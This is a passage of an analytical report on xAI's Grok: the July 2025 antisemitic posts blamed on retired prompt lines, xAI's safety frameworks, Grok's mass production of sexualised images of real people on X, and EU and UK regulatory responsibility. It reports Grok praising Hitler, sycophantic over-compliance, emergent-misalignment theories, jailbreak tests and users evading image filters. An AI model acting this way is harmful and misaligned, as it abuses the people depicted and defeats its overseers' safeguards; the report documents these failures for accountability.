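xAI found the three lines by running what it called ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stops. This is a sound method, and it makes the account more credible than a guess based on reading the prompt. But xAI published no results. It also didn't say whether it had tried removing its own edits from the weekend of 4 July.

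That omission matters because the retired line about offending the politically correct is hard to tell apart from the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had just deliberately added. If the retired line could help lead a chatbot to praise Hitler, the newer one presumably could too. xAI seems to have agreed, since it removed the newer line from Grok 3's prompt after the incident. The timing also suggests that the update was not the whole cause. thezvi places the answers about Democrats and Hollywood before the worst posts, though without exact times. Quiroz-Gutierrez published the one about Democrats less than nine hours after the update, and most of those hours were overnight in America. At least some of the slant was therefore probably there before the retired code returned.

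xAI also left a gap in its account of the tests that it says it runs before changing @grok. Either nobody ran them on this update, perhaps because it looked like routine code and not a change to the bot, or they ran and missed the problem. A skipped test calls for a stricter rule about when to test, whereas a test that missed this calls for better questions. xAI said only that it had added "pre-release processes" and monitoring systems, without describing them.

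### Was the model at fault?

xAI claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean that nobody changed the model that night, which is plausible and which nothing contradicts. It could also mean that the model played no part in what happened, and that is much harder to believe.

The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that the failure seems to have been limited to Grok's public account. The company said that no other service using a Grok model was affected, and thezvi, who doubts that explanation, also found that all reports concerned the public account and none concerned the private Grok tab. If the same model was behaving normally elsewhere, something outside the model must have caused the difference. The comparison is imperfect because nobody outside xAI knows whether the two ran the same version, and the model doesn't usually see a thread full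 of strangers' insults in the tab.

@grok's behaviour after its return also supports xAI a little. Users called for "MechaHitler" to come back, and the account refused and described the episode as a bug. These are only a couple of replies, but the users were pushing in the same direction as before and got a different result. xAI says it also reran the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, which would be a larger test, but it has not published the results.

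These observations don't show how another model would have reacted to the same instructions. thezvi was "very confident" that adding the politically incorrect line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing like this. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the retired instructions, and he did not report an experiment. Still, he seems right about the general point. A robust model will ignore an instruction to match a thread's tone when that tone is genocidal, but @grok's model did not, and three fairly ordinary sentences were enough to override its own restraint.

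Musk's first explanation also seems to criticise the model more than defend it. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, and a model learns compliance largely in training. He put some of the blame on users, who he said had manipulated Grok. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he later called the cause "a system prompt regression". This agrees with xAI's account, because a regression is a fault that a software update introduces or brings back. Musk's two remarks are compatible, since a compliant model that works tolerably under careful instructions can still fail badly when the instructions are careless.

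His remark about "garbage" is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he made it in June, over two weeks before the posts. Musk said there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data" as a reason for retraining Grok, which he was then criticising for repeating the mainstream media. On 13 July, after the incident, he wrote that the internet contains a mountain of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller right-wing one, with little in between. Both remarks show that he thinks training data shapes Grok's politics, but he did not say in either that bad data produced the praise of Hitler.

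Outside researchers mostly thought the model had contributed to the posts. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly started running Grok 4 on X before its launch. She expected that fixing the problem would "probably" require retraining, and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids". If she was right about the early use of Grok 4, xAI's claim would be misleading, because the model would have changed in the same week as the instructions. But CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* attributes the posts to Grok 3, as does Czopek. The only other evidence for a change of model is @grok's reference to an earlier iteration, and chatbots don't reliably identify their own version.

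Another theory, which thezvi treats as the default explanation, is that xAI had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, to shift its politics, and that this changed it more than xAI wanted. He connects this with emergent misalignment, an effect in which a model that learns to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in others. A model pushed hard towards offending liberals might likewise become bigoted more generally. The theory would explain why the replies went so far beyond the instructions. It fits less well with the reports that the private tab was fine, or with thezvi's observation that @grok kept giving ordinary answers elsewhere, including one that blamed Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service for deaths.

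The role of X's own content is easier to establish. The Irish Times (2025) notes that Grok, unlike other chatbots, has access to all of X's data and is therefore more likely to repeat what people post there. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, made a similar point about Grok's training on X posts. xAI's explanation concerns only the posts that @grok reads when it answers, and those posts would be enough to cause the mirroring. Old posts in the training data may have made Grok better at using the memes.

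Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* attributes the posts to both the prompt and new or altered training data, and adds that Grok may have been imitating Musk. In an odd sign of this, @grok answered a question about Musk's past that same week in the first person, as though it were him. But Musk does not post praise of Hitler, so imitation can explain at most why Grok was provocative.

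It seems most likely that the retired instructions set off the worst posts because the model was too ready to follow them and xAI had just made its prompt less cautious. Fine-tuning may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Each of these explanations involves a change or weakness in something xAI controlled. Trolls on X provoked Grok, but anyone who runs a public chatbot has to expect that.

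### The incident under each version of the framework

The February 2025 draft was still in force in July because xAI had missed its own deadline for replacing it. The table applies the four questions to the incident under that draft, then under the later versions as if each had already been in force.

| Version | Actor bound? | Product covered? | Risk covered? | Act required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
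| February 2025 (in force) | xAI, as far as a draft can bind it | No, since Grok 3 and Grok 4 were already in development | No | No, since the thresholds were placeholders |
| August 2025 | xAI | Probably | Not hate speech; sycophancy, a possible cause, is a named concern | No limit on sycophancy; steps after an incident optional |
| December 2025 | xAI | Probably | As in August | As in August, but risk owners must watch for incidents, and comments on X are one source |
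| June 2026 | xAI | Probably | Not by name; xAI could add it | An investigation, if xAI considers the event a critical incident |

The February draft of xAI's framework did not cover models already in development. That excluded Grok 4 and also Grok 3, which had begun training at about the same time. Under that draft, the claim that xAI broke its framework therefore fails whether or not Ringer was right about which model wrote the posts.

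xAI's draft gives "future versions of Grok" as an example of systems not yet in development. The improved @grok of 4 July hardly fits that description, because it was a new prompt on a model from the previous winter. A critic could still argue that it was a future version of Grok, which is a fair reading of the phrase on its own.

Even if the draft had applied, the third question would have been a problem. One passage concerns requests to act "as an agent or tool of mass violence", but approving of mass murder, though vile, gives nobody the means to commit it. The section on loss of control comes closer. There xAI wrote that AI systems might develop values at odds with humanity's interests, and that it did not want Grok to have such values. The episode would be a small example of that danger if fine-tuning had given the model hateful values, but not if the model was only following bad instructions.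 xAI's explanation was bad instructions, which also happens to keep the incident outside its framework.

Musk's phrase "too eager to please" is close to a definition of sycophancy, which the August version of xAI's framework listed as a tendency that may make loss of control more likely. In that version, xAI said it was watching its models' responses so that it could react quickly if the tendency appeared. Sycophancy had arguably appeared in July, on the platform xAI said it was watching. But the framework set no limit on sycophancy, so a bad result would not have stopped a release.

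xAI added that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and that they "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities". It wrote this six weeks after @grok had praised Hitler, and xAI repeated it in December. The statement makes sense only if July doesn't count against the model, either because the instructions were to blame or because xAI considered the problem solved. A more candid text would have mentioned the incident and explained why it did not change the assessment.

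The numerical criterion on biology and chemistry would not have caught the fault. The one based on MASK, the honesty test, might have detected something, since a bot that praises Hitler in a hostile thread and condemns him when not under pressure is inconsistent in roughly the way MASK measures. But xAI would have had to test @grok with the retired instructions in place, which the August version did not require. Even then, the limit was so loose that the bot might have passed.

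xAI's June 2026 text lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but the term refers to Grok manipulating users, and Musk said that users had manipulated Grok. The text would require xAI to investigate the posts if they counted as a critical incident. In July 2025, xAI investigated without that requirement and also switched the bot off. Neither later text would therefore have changed xAI's response much, and neither contains a rule that would have stopped the update from going live.

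After the incident, xAI simulated the threads that had provoked the bad replies. A fairly modest rule would require it to run similar hostile threads through @grok before any change to the text that the model receives, including changes made through code. Such tests could have revealed the July failure before it became public, and they would have a good chance of catching similar ones. The members of Congress who wrote to xAI that July asked about tests of this kind. The company's public statement mentioned testing for "truthfulness and behavior" but no measure of hatred towards any group.

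### Grok 4's first week and the government as a customer

Grok 4's web searches then turned up the "MechaHitler" meme, which came from @grok's posts the week before. The model has no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one, according to xAI's statement of 15 July, quoted by Willison. The statement also addressed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, which Willison had seen it make when asked about Israel and Gaza. xAI edited the prompt to address both problems and published the new lines.

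The retired code was gone by the time these faults appeared, and Grok 4 was a different model that found the text through its own searches. Yet it again used what it found on the internet as a guide to its own identity and opinions. This suggests that xAI's models shared a weakness that the repair of 12 July had not fixed. Ringer had predicted more or less this outcome, with xAI making a series of prompt edits while a problem in the training remained.

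In the same month, xAI announced that Grok 4 would be available to the federal government. The cause of the July posts therefore mattered to government buyers. An agency using Grok in its own software would not inherit a problem in the code written for @grok, but if the model itself did little to prevent such output, the agency would have to add its own safeguards.

CyberScoop reported that on the day of the government announcement, the security company SplxAI published the results of more than 1,000 simulated attacks on Grok 4. Its lead tester said that without a system prompt, the model was "really easy to jailbreak", produced detailed harmful content and was not suitable for business use. A good system prompt made a real difference. SplxAI tested resistance to deliberate attacks, not bigotry, and used a newer model than the one that probably wrote the July posts. Even so, the result is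 consistent with a model that depends heavily on its instructions, which makes a fault in those instructions more dangerous.

### The posts of March 2026

In March 2026, Grok again produced racist posts on X, and the press reported that X's safety teams were investigating. The December 2025 framework, then in force, did not list racist abuse as a risk, and California's new law did not cover it either.

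The mention of X's safety teams is slight evidence about which company is responsible. In July 2025, xAI investigated, repaired the code and said it was removing the posts. If the reports are accurate, people at X were involved in the response by March. But SpaceX owned both companies by then, and "X's safety teams" may just be a journalist's name for staff who work on both.

A second episode does not prove that the July repair failed. xAI had promised to remove a particular piece of retired code and rebuild the system around it, but racist replies can also come from a new prompt, a new model or a determined group of users. Checking whether the old fault had returned would require the instructions that @grok was receiving in March, and xAI had not updated its public copy of the prompts since November 2025.

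The recurrence casts more doubt on xAI's promise, made on the evening of 8 July, to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Keeping that promise would require a filter that checks the finished reply, whatever caused the hate speech. The Irish Times reports that some AI companies use such filters to check an answer before the user sees it. A working filter should have stopped at least the crudest of the March posts, even if their cause was entirely new. xAI did not include one in the list of repairs it published with its apology, and none of the later frameworks mentions a filter for hate speech. Either xAI never built the filter, or it later removed it, or the filter was not good enough.

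xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), dated 7 April, came out a few weeks later. In its single-agent mode, the model complied with 0% of harmful requests, 1% when users tried a jailbreak, and 0% when the jailbreak was in the system prompt. These are very good scores, and the last one might seem to rule out a repeat of July, when the trouble came in through the instructions. But xAI lists them under malicious use, where the danger is a user who wants help with something harmful. @grok's worst posts in July included replies to people who had asked it for an opinion.

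## Sexualised images made with Grok on X, winter 2025–26

A test of malicious requests would have been more relevant to the sexualised images of winter 2025–26, because this time users openly asked for harmful images and Grok produced them. Consumer groups had warned American officials of the danger more than four months earlier.

### The warning of August 2025

On 4 August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and turns them into short videos. Users who animated a picture could choose among four modes, one called "spicy". An xAI employee had already advertised on X that this mode "can do nudity". The day after the release, a journalist at *The Verge* got nude videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity.

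On 14 August, fifteen consumer, privacy and children's groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the tool, in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). In tests three days earlier, the tool had not offered the spicy mode for photographs that users uploaded. It would still animate pictures it had made, which could closely resemble real people. The groups called removing the limit on real photographs "a small moderation choice" that xAI could make at any moment, and predicted "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" if it did.

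They correctly predicted the torrent of images, but it came mainly from @grok's editing of ordinary photographs, not from the spicy video mode. People were also misusing @grok this way before the letter was written. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report by 404 Media about the misuse.

xAI published the August version of its framework six days after the letter and did not mention the problem. It may not have read a letter addressed to officials, but it knew what its own tool could do.

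### From a model's ability to mass harm

Other image generators can also make sexual images of real people, but on X, the product built around the model removed most of the effort that usually limits such abuse.

Any X user could tag @grok under a stranger's picture and describe a change to it, without the stranger's consent. On 29 December 2025, X also began offering a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* describes it as one-click editing. With the photos and the editing tool both on X, an abuser no longer had to find another tool, save the photo and upload it there.

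*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. People routinely used @grok on one another's posts, but the 97.5% includes people who only wanted a fact checked, so it does not measure how many photographs users altered against someone's will.

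@grok then published the picture automatically in the same thread, where the victim's followers could see it. The user did not have to post it from their own account, as they would after making a fake nude with an ordinary app. Each public result also showed other users that the request worked and how to word it.

The number of images rose sharply after Musk shared two joke pictures of this kind on 31 December, one of them of himself. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (*The New York Times*, 2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson found that @grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, a fourteenfold increase. Neither the editing feature nor Musk's publicity required a more capable model. The feature was only two days old when he posted, so nobody can say how much of the rise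 came from each.

The spicy mode probably contributed less directly, because users could have @grok edit a photo without it. But xAI had encouraged people to expect nudity by making it a selling point. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general later sued over the mode, alleging that xAI built it to produce nudity.

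### How many images

The estimates range from one to about 190 images a minute. Apart from the *Times*'s, the best-known estimate is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces part of the CCDH's results. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) covers a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* covers a count by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content.

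| Who counted | Period | Sample | What they counted | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None given; they call the estimate conservative |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images, chosen at random from about 4.6 million | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million | None in its table |
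| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images, collected without a content filter | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, not extrapolated | None given; a manual check of 100 images |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | @grok's images from that day | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour | Not known |
| Copyleaks, in Indicator | 31 December | The images it observed | Non-consensual sexualised images | About one a minute | Not known; it calls the estimate conservative |

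The *Times* and CCDH figures differ mostly because they counted different things. The *Times* counted only women. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. If the share was the same in CCDH's sample, its 65% would fall to about 53% for women alone, which would account for roughly half the gap. The rest probably comes from stricter sorting at the *Times*, which used one AI model to find women and another to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also combined automated tools with manual review, but it counted all swimwear.

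Oh's figure is lower for another reason, which seems to be that she counted fewer images. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026) reports that she classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, a larger share than anyone else found. If both her figures describe the same day, she saw about 7,900 images an hour, while CCDH's total implies an average of 17,500 an hour. She either missed many images or did her count on a day when Grok made fewer than usual. Copyleaks seems to have seen a much smaller share of the images.

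CCDH's main result of 65% has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way, because it comes from a random sample of 20,000 images. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less certain, because it is based on 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found only 30 images of young people in minimal attire among 20,000, but his definition was narrower and his period was mostly before the surge. According to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026), the Canadian Center for Child Protection later identified 65 cases, and authorities already knew some of the children as victims of abuse.

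Definitions cause more uncertainty than sampling does. CCDH's 3 million could include an image of a man who asked @grok to put him in swimming trunks as a joke. CCDH did not look at the original photos or the prompts and did not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate images, and neither is the *Times*'s. The true number is unknown, but it would still be large unless it were a very small fraction of these totals. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. @grok was posting more sexualised images than that every day, though the comparison is uneven because a video takes more work to make than a still picture.

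CCDH is also an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The *Times* reached a figure of the same order using its own data and method, so bias probably does not explain CCDH's result.

### What the companies did

The first admission came from the @grok account, which had posted by 3 January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot may have generated this sentence itself, so it is weak evidence that anyone at xAI was fixing the lapses. Reporters who asked about the problem got the reply "legacy media lies".

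X first put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, and Musk made a similar threat. On 8 January (9 January in several reports, perhaps because of time zones), X limited image creation through @grok to people who pay for premium features. Common Sense Media attributes the restriction to xAI and accuses it of making money from the abuse. Futurism (2026) points out that paying users could still undress people in images.

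The more important limits came on 14 January. DW quotes a statement, which it credits to X's safety team, that technical measures would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) adds that this restriction also applied to paying users, and that image creation through the account would remain a paid feature. X would also block users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear where the law forbids it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the ban on editing, by contrast, applied everywhere.

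News organisations disagreed about which company issued the statement. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attribute it to xAI. X is the better attribution because its safety team signed the statement. But the team could have been announcing a change made by xAI's engineers, who seem to be responsible for changing which images Grok generates.

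None of these limits on @grok applied to Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, which children under 17 can see in American cinemas only with an adult. That standard might be reasonable for invented characters, but it does not address whether a real person has agreed to appear.

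### Whether the limits worked

The restrictions made a large difference on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's report, found that the share of @grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Charging for the feature would mainly reduce the number of images, not the sexual share, so someone had probably tightened @grok's behaviour before the announcement on the 14th. A week later, the account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still putting women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This suggests that the block targeted certain garments more than the altering of people's images without their consent.

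Existing images were removed more slowly. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on 15 January.

The separate tools undermined the limits on X. In mid-January, journalists at *The Guardian* used Grok Imagine to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them undressing. They could then post the videos on X without any sign of moderation, according to LiFO's *Το X επιτρέπει ακόμη την ανάρτηση σεξουαλικού περιεχομένου* (in Greek). On 15 January, testers at Common Sense Media still found it relatively easy to make revealing deepfakes with a free account. They said users could get round the limits with milder wording or virtual private networks, which hide a user's country.

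In the most systematic test of the chatbot, nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and each other, with invented stories in which the subject had not consented, according to NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had told Grok that the subject was vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture was meant to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily have arisen by chance in samples this small, and Reuters could not tell what had caused it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or near-identical request.

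In June, *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women, and of at least one member of Congress, on Grok's website, some of which had spread to X. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) says that users were getting round the filters with veiled descriptions, and that X removed some posts after *WIRED* asked about them. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to evading the limits were circulating openly. These reports show that abuse continued, but *WIRED* was looking for examples and did not measure how often Grok refuses.

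The latest test, which *The Guardian* published on 1 October 2026, is less informative about the January limits. Grok and ChatGPT both removed a Muslim woman's headscarf from a picture on request, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so no real person's consent was involved. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the chatbots refused some requests to remove dresses. Companies seem to have built their filters around nudity, and other edits that humiliate a person by changing her clothes can apparently still get through.

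### The framework and the images

When the surge began, the version of the framework in force was one day old. xAI had dated it 30 December, the day after the editing feature appeared on X. xAI could have taken the August warning into account when writing it.

The first of the four questions is difficult because the framework binds xAI and not X Corp., but the features that did most of the damage were part of X. They let users prompt Grok under strangers' photos and put the results in public threads.

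The framework probably covered the product, even if Grok Imagine counts as a separate model, because xAI did not limit the framework to frontier models until June.

The case against xAI mostly fails on the question of risk, because none of the risks named in the framework fits these images. The best remaining argument is xAI's basic refusal policy on serious crimes, which would cover a request to sexualise a photo of a small child. Whether the policy covers similar requests about adults depends on local law, and many of the swimwear pictures probably broke no law.

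A breach of the policy is hard to prove, even for sexualised images of children. The policy sets no refusal rate, so a critic would have to show that xAI had failed to train or instruct its image tools to refuse such requests, and the evidence for that is inside the company. The number of successful requests suggests only that any such training was poor.

xAI's risk owners had the job of watching comments on X, which by early January was full of complaints. One woman wrote on 5 January that she had not given her permission and told @grok to delete the picture. But the framework did not oblige xAI to act on such complaints. In July 2025, xAI had switched off @grok's replies about sixteen hours after the faulty update. This time, two weeks passed between the start of the surge and the announced ban on editing real people.

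The restriction to paying users resembles a safeguard in the December text, which says that xAI may reserve some functions for "trusted parties". On X, however, users needed only a subscription. Payment may make an abuser easier to identify, but it does not show that a user can be trusted with other people's photographs.

The June 2026 text would have allowed xAI to re-evaluate its model because of the editing feature, or to add these images to its list of risks, but would not have required either. xAI wrote that text after five months of public argument about the images, so it probably left them out deliberately.

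### Whether other rules cover the harm

xAI could reply that a framework of this kind is meant for catastrophes, and that X's rules and the criminal law deal with everything else. Much of this is reasonable. People who know how to test a model for help with nerve agents are not necessarily the right people to write rules about photographs, and a framework that covers every harm might handle the gravest ones less carefully. Sexual images of children are already illegal. By the consumer groups' count, 38 American states had laws against AI-made intimate images in August 2025. X has rules against such images too, and a large operation to enforce them. It says that it acted against 780,000 accounts in a single month of 2026 over child abuse material.

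It is more doubtful whether the other rules cover the rest. A platform's rules mostly govern what users upload, but the platform's own chatbot made and posted these pictures. X could suspend the user who asked for a picture, but by then it was already in the thread.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year what risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had produced three such reports and that none of them mentioned Grok. The reports did cover this kind of harm, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". xAI's safety framework covered Grok but left out this harm. Although the two companies had the same owner from March 2025, neither had published an assessment of the risk that users would make sexualised images from each other's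 photographs with Grok.

Criminal law also usually acts after the harm is done, against users who may be anonymous or abroad, and it doesn't cover many pictures that most people would find degrading. In its requests to Grok, Reuters deliberately avoided full nudity and explicit acts, which American law might cover, but Grok still produced pictures that the subject had supposedly refused. Europe's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect only in December 2026, almost a year after the surge.

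The reply is therefore a better defence of the framework than of xAI. A company can sensibly leave sexual images out of a document about catastrophes if it has another document that sets a pre-release test for them. Neither xAI nor X seems to have published such a test.

### A feature that worked as offered

When @grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed a faulty update. Whatever the model itself contributed, nobody had intended that output. The sexualised images of the following winter did not require a fault in the code, because users were asking for altered photographs and X had just released a feature that made them. Common Sense Media reports that X and xAI blamed users' requests and "adversarial hacking". Some people did share ways to get past the filters, but in the first days a short, plain request was often enough.

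The repairs differed for the same reason. In July, xAI could remove the old instructions and keep everything it wanted @grok to do. In January, the companies had to take away part of a popular feature, and a company will naturally find it harder to give up something that brings in users than to fix a fault it never wanted. X's head of product had just announced that engagement over four days in early January was the highest in the platform's history, though he did not mention the images.

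Testing the model could have caught part of the problem. With only nine reporters and 55 requests, Reuters found that Grok complied most of the time, and rival chatbots' refusals showed that refusing was technically possible. xAI could have run the same test before releasing the feature if someone had been responsible for doing so.

The number of people a feature hurts depends on its refusal rate, how many requests users send, whose photographs they concern and who sees the results. Suppose xAI had applied its limit for biology questions to sexualised images, so that Grok granted fewer than 1 in 20 requests. Out of 3 million requests, it could still have produced nearly 150,000 images. The real number would probably be lower, because many people stop asking when a tool keeps refusing, but it could still be far too high for a feature that posts every result in public. The same model with the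 same refusal rate would do much less damage in a private app that edited only photographs of the user.

A framework built on testing models would therefore need a separate review of each feature to check whose pictures it can change, whether those people have agreed, and where the result appears. xAI could do this without new scientific research. The fifteen groups that wrote to regulators in August foresaw the danger from the menu options, without access to the model's internals.

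## Which company European and British regulators hold responsible

European Union law already requires platforms, but not developers, to review some new features before launch. Most European and British law that bears on Grok similarly assigns duties by role, such as running a platform, supplying a model or deciding how to use personal data. One post by @grok can therefore involve several companies, and a regulator that names only X has not necessarily cleared xAI.

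The company that regulators name most often is X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), which runs X in the EU from Dublin.

| Law | Role that carries the duty | Named so far | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, fine of December 2025 | Provider of a very large online platform | XIUC, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Elon Musk | €120 million; X.AI Holdings has asked the EU's General Court to annul it |
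| EU Digital Services Act, Grok case | The same | X | Undecided on 3 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | xAI, as a signatory of the code of practice | No public case against xAI known by early December 2026 |
| EU data protection law, in Ireland | Controller of personal data | XIUC | Inquiries from April 2025 and February 2026; no decision known |
| UK data protection law | Controller of personal data | XIUC and X.AI LLC | Investigation since 3 February 2026; no outcome known |
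| UK Online Safety Act | Provider of a service on which users share content | XIUC | Open; narrowed on 14 October 2026 |

### X's duty to assess Grok before launch

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, designated X as one of them in April 2023. Every year X must look for systemic risks from its service and related systems, and reduce the ones it finds. Under the DSA, these risks include the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, so the law covers much more everyday abuse than xAI's framework does.

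Before deploying a new function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks, a platform must also assess it. The button for editing other people's photographs is an obvious candidate.

The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January 2026. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying "Grok's functionalities into its platform", and whether X sent it a special risk report before deployment. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", though opening a case does not decide it.

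Under this approach, X's duty comes from adding Grok's functions to its platform, so it hardly matters whether the chatbot is another company's product. xAI's Grok 4 model card supports the Commission's position, since it described X Corp. as the company deploying the model on X.

SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), a notice for technology lawyers, describes Grok as "developed by the provider of X". This wording treats the developer and the platform as one, and is less precise than the Commission's formal decision on the subject a few weeks earlier.

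The case is mainly about sexualised images, but its background includes the antisemitic posts of July 2025. The Commission had asked X about those posts in September 2025, according to Sigmalive's Greek-language report *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. When the case opened, a Commission spokesman mentioned antisemitic content alongside the images. He also dismissed X's decision to limit image tools to subscribers, saying that child abuse material was not a premium privilege.

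At the same time, the Commission extended an older inquiry to cover X's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission can carry out inspections or impose interim measures, and that the Irish media regulator is supporting it.

Vergnolle makes the strongest published argument that X failed in its duty. She examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In her view, X therefore had to include Grok in its annual risk reports, but it did not. She also found that the reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access. Those measures do little for a child whose photograph an adult has altered.

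The missing pages in the annual reports make it less likely that X had taken the risk seriously. They do not prove that X skipped the special report, which it could have sent to the Commission separately.

Vergnolle also cites press reports on internal documents that say Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, X was relying on those few people, presumably at xAI, to reduce a risk that X itself was legally required to reduce.

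The case had produced no decision more than ten months after it opened. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that in early January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year. If the case runs into 2027, the Commission will presumably need to extend that order.

### Who counts as the provider of X

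The best evidence of whom the Commission might hold responsible for Grok is its decision of 5 December 2025 against X, although that case was not about Grok. The Commission fined X €120 million for a deceptive "verified" badge, a poor public register of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision at the end of January, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The Commission has since published it too (MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*).

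The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) is addressed to XIUC, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk, which it collectively calls "the provider of X". The similarly named X.AI Corp., which the Commission describes as active in artificial intelligence, is not an addressee. So the Commission read "provider" to include Musk and the holding company above xAI, but not the developer itself.

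In 2024 the Commission initially treated Musk and every company he controlled as the provider, including SpaceX, the brain-implant company Neuralink, a tunnelling company and X.AI. X objected that only the company offering the service in the EU could be its provider, and that the others worked in unrelated markets.

The final reasoning is narrower, and goes roughly like this:

1. The DSA does not define "provider", so the word has its ordinary meaning, which covers any person or economic unit that provides a service.
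2. A subsidiary may be unable to decide how the service works, in which case the rules can only be effective if they also bind the parent that does decide.
3. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary presumably has decisive influence over it, unless someone shows otherwise. X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which indirectly owned all of XIUC.
4. Musk controlled the companies at the top and announced important changes to the badge and to data access himself, so he belonged to the unit as well.

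The Commission took much of this from competition law, where courts have long held parent companies responsible for what their subsidiaries do. Fabbri concludes that the approach ensures the fine reaches all the relevant stakeholders. That seems right for a case about badges and advertisements, but in a case about Grok, the most obvious omission would be xAI, which made the chatbot.

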